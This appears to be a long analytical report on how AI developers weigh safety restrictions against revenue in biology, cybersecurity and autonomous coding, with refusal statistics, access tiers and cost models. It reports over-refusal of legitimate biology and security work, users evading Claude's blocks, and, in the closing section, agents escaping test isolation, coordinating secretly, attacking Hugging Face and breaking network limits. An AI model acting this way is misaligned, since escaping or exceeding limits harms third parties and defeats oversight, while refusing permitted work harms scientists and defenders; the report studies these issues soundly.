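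Classifiers add a second barrier. Anthropic's version starts from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which the company calls a constitution. A language model turns the list into many example conversations, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), which introduced the method, reported that it increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of real-world requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

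*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes the system's successor, which needs much less extra computing, about 1%. It runs a very light check on the main model's internal activity and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. It refused about 0.05% of real-world requests.

These drawbacks alone would create almost no conflict between profit and safety in biology, since the firm in the one-firm model willingly accepted any restriction that removed less than 12% of the benefits. But the 0.05% false refusal rate is an average over all traffic, and most users never ask about biology. If 1% of requests concern advanced biology and every false refusal falls among them, the system wrongly refuses 5% of those requests, and it might refuse a far larger share of a virologist's.

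The figure also excludes requests that the developer means to block. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks and that an older model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead. These blocks are not classifier errors, but a scientist with a harmless project still loses access to the best model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) lists safeguards in general, along with price and data retention, as subjects of customer feedback that Fable 5.1 addressed.

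In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, but outsiders have only the company's word for this. If the company is right, at least two-fifths of the earlier blocks added no protection.

### Where the line between questions falls

Marshall and colleagues built BioTIER, a set of 542 test questions, to measure how precisely models separate dangerous biology from the rest. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions and sorted them into three groups:

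- Catastrophe avoidance (249 questions) covers the narrowest and most dangerous topics, such as getting around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.
- Dual-use research (149 questions) covers methods that working scientists need but that others could misuse, such as general virus engineering.
- Related biology (144 questions) covers harmless science, including general questions about risky subjects, such as how viruses evolve or how laboratories stay safe.

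A model should refuse an ordinary user's questions from the first two groups and answer those from the third. Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models from ten developers each question ten times between April and July 2026.

| Model | Questions correctly refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.20 (May) | 80.2% | 95–98% |
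| GPT-5.5 (May) | 67.2% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (May) | 45.5% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (July) | 73.5% | within about 2 points of May |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98–100% |

The most cautious models also refuse harmless questions most often, as the four-step argument would predict. But these refusals rise steeply only near the top of the caution scale, where Claude's scores are. Between May and July, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing under half of the risky questions to refusing nearly three-quarters, and it still answered almost all of the harmless ones. By July, nearly all of its refusals came from a filter outside the model, up from none in May. Google seems to have made the model considerably more cautious with almost no effect on ordinary biologists.

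Scientists in some fields also lose more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually refused five of the six harmless questions about how pathogens evolve and half of those about laboratory safety. Across all the harmless questions on subjects near the boundary, it refused 23 of 60, or 38%. Marshall and colleagues conclude that the safeguards are too strict near that boundary, not across biology in general. That is mostly right, but the model also refused 10 of the 84 questions on ordinary subjects, including half of those on protein engineering, which matters a great deal to drug companies. Opus 4.7 usually refused a third of the protein engineering questions. Neither model usually refused any question on cancer and other non-infectious diseases, genetics, biochemistry or cell biology. The figures for individual subjects are rough because each subject had only six questions.

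Scientists who study pathogens lose the most, and a more precise classifier would only partly help them. The table counts refusals of the 149 dual-use questions as correct, but a virologist might ask many of these questions in an ordinary week. The 149 questions make up 37% of everything a perfect model would refuse.

For this reason, Marshall and colleagues propose different rules for different users. Developers would remove the most dangerous material from training data and refuse it to everyone except researchers checking that the removal worked. Verified scientists whose institutions oversee them could ask the dual-use questions, with tighter limits on officially listed pathogens and toxins. Everyone could ask the rest. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that verified users might share their credentials, that impostors might pass the checks, and that identity is easier to confirm than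 intent.

BioTIER is a limited measure of safety. It records whether a model gives a substantive answer, but not whether the answer is accurate or useful to an attacker, and it doesn't test jailbreaks or long conversations. Its results also show that one developer's caution provides little protection by itself, because DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 questions that models should refuse. A customer or an attacker whom Claude turns away can try another model, although it may be less capable.

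### How separable biology is

No developer has published how much of its biology business lies near the blocked topics, so any estimate has to be based on the kinds of work customers do. A company developing cancer or diabetes drugs rarely needs to know how to engineer a virus. If the classifiers were as precise as BioTIER's categories, such a company would hardly notice them. The restricted topics are close to the core work of vaccine developers, infectious-disease laboratories and some makers of gene therapies, which often use modified viruses to carry genes into cells. Most commercial biology work can probably be separated from the dangerous topics, except for a small group of customers whose work hardly can be.

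Current products separate dangerous biology from the rest less well than that. Fable blocks most biology research tasks, while BioTIER's designers think that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge is dangerous enough to withhold from everyone. Part of the difference comes from imprecise classifiers and should shrink, as the fall in Fable's blocks suggests. Another part may be a deliberate margin against jailbreaks, which could grow if models approach CB-2, because each failure could then do more harm.

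The boundary is open to dispute even in principle. BioTIER's most restricted group includes detailed questions about how viruses enter cells, how they evade immunity and how to judge whether a pathogen could cause a pandemic. Vaccine developers and public health agencies study all three, but under the proposal even verified scientists could not ask a model such detailed questions about them. In Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, David Kainer, a computational biologist at the University of Queensland, warned that malicious and normal research often use very similar methods of analysis, so overly strict limits could hinder beneficial work.

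Developers can recover some of the lost sales by checking customers' identities, as they also do for hacking tools. But these checks work best against novices, who have no laboratory to vouch for them. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The five cases all involved researchers outside the United States. In one, the users planned experiments to help a dangerous bird flu virus spread more easily among mammals. Legitimate laboratories run similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, as Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* points out. Some of the users had found ways around the restrictions after Claude blocked their first requests,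 which was one warning sign.

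## Cyber expertise: selling one skill to defenders and withholding it from attackers

Security teams look for flaws in software and decide which ones matter. Attackers start by doing the same, so a developer can't block the topic without also blocking defenders. Most biologists, by contrast, never ask about dangerous viruses, so a developer can block that topic and keep most of them as customers.

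Suppose a company's engineers suspect that its web server has 200 flaws and can't repair them all this week. They need to know which ones an intruder could use. The surest way to find out is to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, and run it against a test copy of the server. An attacker would want the same code. Shao (2026) points out in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that restrictions on general-purpose models can therefore block legitimate security work too. Cloudflare, which protects websites, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for this kind of work on its own live code. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that the model could combine minor bugs and write code to check whether an attacker could exploit them.

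Some tasks are clearly defensive or clearly offensive. Anthropic lets anyone use its public models to review code, repair known problems and look for flaws in source code they own. It blocks the deployment of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, even for most of the professional testers it has approved. Work between these extremes, such as proving that a flaw is exploitable, is harder to classify.

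A classifier can't settle those cases from the request alone, because a defender and an attacker may type the same words. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* called it "a major challenge" to make cyber safeguards both strong and precise, and said that no developer, to the company's knowledge, had yet built good enough ones. A week later, Anthropic released a public model and accepted some loss of precision in its safeguards, which blocked dual-use security work in general. To sell a model for that work, a developer has to find out who the user is.

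### What the models can do

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on a simulated network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in 6 of 10 in a later test. By April 2026 the model had also found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had remained for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic said the model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering.

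The makers of the Firefox browser saw AI's ability to find security bugs grow quickly. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, helped them find 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. With Mythos Preview, they found 271 vulnerabilities, which they fixed in Firefox 150, Stokel-Walker reports. They may have searched more thoroughly the second time, so the model may not account for all of the increase.

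OpenAI's "Critical" threshold describes a more advanced ability. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* quotes it as covering "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" and new attack strategies that a model devises and executes from start to finish against well-protected systems. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers don't know about.

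In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not reach this threshold. OpenAI described it as better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. In tests on two browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of exploits but did not assemble a complete one by itself. This gap made wide sales easier to justify, because defenders could use more of the model's skill than attackers could.

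The gap narrowed within months. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said that Astra could discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance at every stage (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was somewhat more reassuring. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two accounts are compatible if many well-protected systems are not fully hardened.

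OpenAI then built a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical and released to a few vetted customers on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of those 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown. Shao reports that this was more than five times as many Linux exploits as researchers had developed with GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

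These figures come from OpenAI, although Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified the 81 browser flaws as high severity, according to The Indian Express. The Linux exploits would give full control of a machine to someone who already had ordinary access to it, so an outsider would first need another way in. TechCrunch put the cost of the Linux work at $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That is less than $1,300 per flaw, which is cheap for a software maker or for a criminal group that had the same model.

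### How one model becomes two products

Anthropic first split a model into a public version, Fable, and a less restricted version, Mythos, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* explains. Because both versions share one underlying model, Anthropic can loosen the restrictions for one customer without training anything new.

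OpenAI makes its cyber models by training existing models further. To make GPT-5.6-Cyber, it trained GPT-5.6 Sol to do some security tasks better and refuse fewer risky requests, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but it wrote worse vulnerability reports. Sol also performed best on a harder exploitation test with the standard limit of 300 turns. Customers who paid for GPT-5.6-Cyber were therefore getting a model that refused fewer risky requests but was only sometimes more skilful. GPT-6 Cyber seems to offer more, since OpenAI says it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse.

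Separate training keeps some of the added skill out of the public product, but some danger remains. Astra is itself rated Critical, so OpenAI relies on safeguards to contain its public version, much as Anthropic does with Fable. Someone who got past those safeguards would have a very capable hacking tool.

Splitting a model into two versions lets a developer sell its general abilities to everyone and lose sales mainly among security customers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific work by agents, so the safeguards barely affected that kind of work. Other customers may notice them more. Fried reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop tasks unrelated to security, including long agent tasks. A customer using ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool may then have to review the flagged action.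 If a business connects to the model through its own software, the task stops.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more. In one cyber evaluation, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). OpenAI presented this as an improvement in refusing inappropriate requests but acknowledged that Astra might also refuse legitimate ones.

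### Vetted access, step by step

At first, Anthropic chose the customers itself. In April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the general public, but hoped to offer models of the same class widely once it had better safeguards against their most dangerous outputs. By June about 200 organisations had access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that many others wanted access, and that some spent two months lobbying the company.

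In October Anthropic replaced this arrangement with an application process, the Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. The programmes differ mainly in who can join and what each tier unlocks.

| Tier | Who can join | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming that flaws are real |
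| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only | Simulated attacks on systems the customer has permission to test |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | A small group authorised to test high-risk systems, such as power grids and flight systems | Tests of those systems, with the fewest blocks |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | General-purpose models without the outer cyber filter |
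| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations doing advanced work | Models trained specially for security |

Anthropic requires applicants for Defense Access to prove their identity and have a subscription. For Red Team Access, it also verifies the company and requires a business subscription and a login method that resists phishing, the theft of passwords through fake messages, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications within a few days, but Red Team reviews may take weeks, and a qualifying organisation gets Defense Access while it waits. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the highest tier.

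OpenAI also verifies applicants' identities and asks them for legal statements about how they will use the models. Since September it has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful. Google runs a similar programme, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

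Anthropic and OpenAI continue to supervise customers after approving them. Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI monitors its members and encourages those who use its coding tool to turn on a feature that checks an agent's riskier actions before they run. With GPT-6 Cyber, it added identity checks and made the model check in with OpenAI more often during high-risk work. These measures guard against approved customers who misuse the model and agents that stray beyond the systems they have permission to test.

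Both companies have published tests of what their access tiers allow. At each tier, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten multistage cyber operations. OpenAI measured how often its models responded to requests for advanced work, such as developing exploits.

| Customer's access | Anthropic: operations completed | OpenAI: requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 0 of 50 | 1.5% |
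| Defensive tier (Defense or Blue) | 4 of 50 | 2.0% |
| Offensive-testing tier (Red Team or Red) | 34 of 50 | 95.0% |

The two columns measure different things, and OpenAI's last figure is for a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In both columns, though, the defensive tiers unlock very little of this advanced work, while the testing tiers unlock nearly all of it. Anthropic's 34 successes are effectively the same as the 67.6% that Opus 5.5 achieved with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). A dishonest Red Team customer would therefore have almost the full skill of the model, apart from the few actions that stay blocked.

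The defensive tiers score low partly by design, because the tests consist largely of work those tiers are meant to refuse. The scores measure how much offensive skill the tiers still provide, but not how well they serve defenders. Neither company seems to have published how often its defensive tier blocks ordinary defensive work, the figure that would best predict lost sales.

### What access costs, and who pays

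When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, it offered up to $100 million of free use and said it would later charge $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, about a third as much, and a faster mode costs twice that. The public version has the same standard price, so Anthropic doesn't appear to charge extra for looser safeguards. OpenAI listed no prices in its announcement of the two Daybreak tiers.

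The research firm Gartner expects worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity to reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the 2025 total, Shao reports. Only part of this will go to the companies that train models. OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical revenue stream, according to Forlini, and it made them a priority for its new chief revenue officer, who comes from the security software industry.

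Vetting probably turns away a smaller share of this revenue than of applicants. Banks, cloud companies and security firms are likely to be among the largest buyers, and they can easily prove who they are and which systems they own. Freelance researchers and small firms find this harder, but they also buy less. The four-step argument still holds because the developer loses some customers, but it loses less than it would by withholding the skill from everyone.

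Developers can also reach small customers through larger ones. OpenAI lets companies such as Accenture, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks build its cyber models into their own products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A hospital that would never apply for Daybreak can then get some of the benefit through a security company it already pays.

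Anthropic takes this further by selling only the results of the model's work. Customers of its Claude Security product choose some of their own code for Mythos to scan, and they receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. They can't ask Mythos to write an exploit because they never interact with it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model, and that handing over only a patch or an alert greatly reduces the risk. Anthropic bills the scans as ordinary token use, so it earns money from the dangerous model without giving most customers access to it.

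Patches are the easiest form of cyber expertise to sell separately from attack skills, but they cover only part of what security teams do. Professional testers who simulate intruders need to direct the model, change the plan and try again, which they can't do with a list of patches. Patches can also help attackers. According to Digital Trends' *AI agents are already breaking the rules in cyber tests*, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could produce working exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox patches. Users therefore need to install published fixes quickly.

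### Removing the skill during training

Vetted access works only while the developer controls the model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, releases open-weight models, so it can't check who uses them or withdraw them later. The Indian Express reports that Moonshot instead tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's cyber skill by removing cyber-related data from the training text and from the environments in which the model practised tasks. Moonshot said it did not want to release an open model that would advance the frontier of cyber capability.

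The filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the result. If it is right, the filtered model missed twice as many points as the unfiltered one but still outperformed its predecessor. Filtering seems to have made the new model less dangerous, though still more dangerous than the old one.

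Filtering worked better in the small biology models of O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, possibly because hacking depends less on specialized facts and more on general skill with code. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber abilities to its strong coding and reasoning. A developer can delete every text about hacking from the training data, but few programmers would buy a model that had also lost the ability to understand complicated programs.

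Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro kept its general coding skills. Those skills matter more to its sales than the cyber score, because far more customers want help with programming than with finding exploits. But The Indian Express gives no coding score for either version, so the claim is hard to judge. Moonshot could settle it by publishing both models' scores on the same coding tests.

Those tests should also check whether the code is secure. A model that has seen fewer examples of flaws might write programs that work but are easier to break into, and an ordinary coding test could miss this. Outsiders might also undo the filtering by training the model further on the missing data, as other researchers partly did with the biological model Evo 2.

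### What defenders object to

Security professionals complain that safeguards can deny them help when they need it most. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini reports that Hugging Face's staff tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but the models refused, and the company said it had to use an open Chinese model instead.

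OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue the next month. Alex Goller, a security architect at Illumio, said that it closed the gap that had left Hugging Face's staff without frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. But vetted access works much better for organisations that join before they need it, because one that has just discovered an intruder can't wait days for approval.

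Some researchers think Blue is still too weak. They told TechCrunch that its limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI's own test partly supports their view, since Blue users got answers to only 2% of the advanced requests. OpenAI says people who need help with such requests can apply for Red. It has also opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers and is letting more Blue members test Astra. Anthropic, by contrast, doesn't currently admit individual researchers to its Red Team tier, however good their record.

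How strong this complaint is depends on how capable the attackers' open models are. If those models are much weaker than Astra, a defender using a restricted Astra may still have the better tool. If they are about as capable as Astra, the restriction mostly hinders the defender.

Data retention causes a different problem. A security team's questions may describe unfixed flaws in its employer's systems, and if an AI company stores those questions, thieves could steal them from there too. But a developer that deletes everything immediately can't look back for signs of misuse. For now, Anthropic lets eligible customers keep existing agreements under which it stores none of their data. It is also building a system that would run automated safety checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI lets customers opt out of having their Daybreak use train its models, but opting out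 doesn't stop OpenAI from monitoring them.

The developers acknowledge that caution has drawbacks. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, said the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might not reach the model, according to Axios. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that Astra's abilities would help defenders but could also make attackers more effective without the right safeguards, Fried reports. Both companies have since widened access, which suggests that either the first restrictions were stricter than necessary or the companies became willing to accept more risk, though outsiders can't easily tell which.

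### The case for letting defenders go first

Differential access is the policy of giving defenders better or earlier access than attackers. Its supporters argue that a developer should judge a restriction by how it changes the balance between the two sides, since blocking a model also prevents the repairs people would have made with it.

Suppose that unrestricted sales of a cyber model would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe by helping attackers, and remove 0.1 points by helping defenders, for no net change. If vetting lets through 90% of the defensive work and 20% of the misuse, the yearly risk falls by 0.07 points. If it lets through only 10% of the defensive work and the same 20% of the misuse, the risk rises by 0.01 points. With these invented figures, vetted sales reduce the risk only if vetting admits a larger share of the defensive work than of the misuse,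 so a developer could fail by being too strict as well as by being too lax.

Defenders also have an advantage because repairing a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who installs the new version, whereas an attacker has to break into each victim separately. A head start lets defenders make such repairs before attackers have equally good tools. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, dozens of security leaders signed an open letter arguing that the move could slow this work. Peter Swire, who studies cybersecurity at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Stokel-Walker that banks and other operators of critical infrastructure should use the strongest AI available to check their systems for flaws.

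Project Glasswing provides the most evidence so far. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that more than 33,000 of these have been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

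Far fewer flaws appear to have been fixed than found. Punto Informatico reports just over 9,300 patches, or about one for every 14 flaws. The real gap may be smaller, since one patch can fix several flaws and the survey data are incomplete. But finding a flaw without fixing it leaves it just as useful to an attacker, so defenders' head start helps only if they fix the flaws before it ends. How long the head start lasts depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier.

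Both developers are now helping with some of the repairs. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software. OpenAI sent the maintainers of Linux proposed patches along with 304 critical findings. Much open-source software depends on volunteers or small foundations, and someone who knows the code still has to check each patch before it reaches users.

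## Long autonomous work and coding: paying for less human supervision

Checking customers' identities protects against people who want to do harm. It helps much less with long autonomous work, because an agent can do damage while carrying out a reasonable task for an honest customer. Not having to supervise the agent is much of what that customer pays for. Businesses have delegated more long autonomous work to agents in programming than in any other field, so coding agents provide the best evidence of what less supervision is worth.

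### What customers buy

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, plans a change to a program, writes it, tests it and corrects its own mistakes. It was released as a research preview in February 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A year later, its annualized revenue exceeded $2.5 billion, an analyst told Morningstar. Anthropic does not appear to have published a later figure for Claude Code, but the company's total revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Financial Express, 2026).

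The S-1 also indicates how much more customers spend when they use the agent. In the third quarter, people on Anthropic's Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets the heaviest Claude Code users against the average user without it.

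OpenAI's rival product, Codex, had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, over six times as many as in February. About a fifth were office workers rather than programmers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reported that daily use grew tenfold from early August to the autumn. OpenAI seems to have published no revenue figure for Codex alone. But its president, Greg Brockman, said that coding agents found their market in the third quarter and that business sales then overtook consumer sales, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. OpenAI's revenue that quarter was $10 billion, up nearly 50% from the previous quarter, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars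 nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

Coding also accounts for a large share of use. Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of what people do with Claude, found in September 2025 that computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of conversations in the Claude app and 44% of the traffic from customers' own software. Those figures are more than a year old and measure tasks rather than revenue.

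In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how long Claude Code works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The median run was about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. Customers were therefore beginning to leave agents alone for longer, but only for a small part of their work.

### How longer runs become revenue

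华尔街见闻 reports that Anthropic earned $13.06 billion, about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, from customers who pay by use, and $3.22 billion from subscriptions. Revenue from customers who pay by use depends on how many agents they run, how long the agents run and how many tokens the agents use per hour.

Suppose an agent reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000 in an hour. At Claude Fable 5.2's standard price, before discounts, that costs the customer $20. An eight-hour run costs $160, and five agents working in parallel overnight cost $800. If the agent instead has to wait three minutes for someone to approve its next step after every two minutes of work, it works for only 24 minutes of each hour, and the developer earns $8 an hour. Each job still needs the same number of tokens, so the developer loses revenue only because the customer gets through fewer jobs. The loss grows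 when agents run in parallel, because a person who is busy approving one agent's steps has little time to start four more.

Long runs can also use more tokens per step. An agent usually re-reads its record of the task before each new step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the agent reads 55,000 tokens over 10 steps and about 5 million over 100. Developers charge less for text the model has just read, and agents shorten their records as they go, so the bill rises less steeply than this, but it can still grow faster than the number of steps.

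Anthropic's existing business customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, based on a retention figure reported by Financial Express. Some of that increase must come from more employees using Claude rather than from longer runs. Companies of all kinds are now limiting what their engineers spend on AI, Hindustan Times reports. One consultant said that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), though this account is second-hand. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

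Cheaper models add to the pressure to delegate more. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, so customers would have to delegate about two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much as it did before.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR measures autonomy with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results to find the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

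| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (released March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (evaluated March 2026) | at least 16 hours |

The GPT-5 figure comes from a table that METR published in January 2026, before a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the last row shows only that Mythos Preview reached the limit of what those tasks can reliably measure. METR does not appear to have published measurements for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. In the January table, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

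A 16-hour horizon means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, though it may finish them much faster. Businesses usually need a higher success rate. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that an agent may have a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. If so, a model with a 50% horizon of *T* completes a task of length *t* with probability 0.5^(*t*/*T*). With a 16-hour horizon, the success rate would be 80% on tasks of about five hours and 99% only on tasks of 14 minutes.

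Ord's formula is a simplification, but it explains why many customers still check the work. A company that needs to be right 99 times in 100 can't yet leave an AI to do a two-day job unchecked. As time horizons lengthen, fewer jobs will need a person to check the work along the way, and customers will be less willing to pay for one.

### Why an honest customer is not enough

Longer runs add risk in part because the agent takes more actions before anyone reviews them. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being a harmful mistake, the chance of at least one mistake before review is 1% for an agent that stops after 10 actions and 63% for one that stops after 1,000. By then the agent may also have built further work on the mistake, which makes it harder to find and undo.

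Useful agents also need wide permissions. An agent with the password to a database can delete it, whereas a chatbot can only give bad advice that someone must then act on. Outsiders can also misuse the agent's access while its honest owner is away, by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads.

In coding, the harm can also come long after the run, because a security flaw in finished software does nothing until somebody finds it. People have less and less time to look for these flaws. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026) reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Engineers there now spend more of their time directing and reviewing AI work, but someone who needed half an hour to read a day's code in 2024 would now need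 over 22 hours.

At scale, even a very rare failure happens regularly. Suppose an agent commits one serious unauthorised act per 100,000 runs. If customers start a million runs a day, it will commit ten such acts a day, or 3,650 a year. A developer that tested the agent 10,000 times before release would have a 90% chance of seeing none. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, it would need about 300,000 test runs.

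The failure rate also has to fall as fast as use grows to keep the number of incidents level. When Codex's daily use rose tenfold in about three months, OpenAI would have needed to cut the rate by 90% in that time. Most of these incidents would be far from catastrophic. But copies of a model share its flaws, so a situation that makes one agent fail may make thousands fail at once. This is much less likely with thousands of human employees.

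### What agents did in 2026

In the first risk factor in its S-1, Anthropic says that its models have already behaved in unintended ways, including by "taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed" (quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, 2026).

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that it believed it had isolated from one another and from the internet. METR's investigation found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably carried it out.

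At the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the first in April. Anadolu Agency reported that one model released harmful software that ran on 15 systems. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past the network limits on a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused some of its training.

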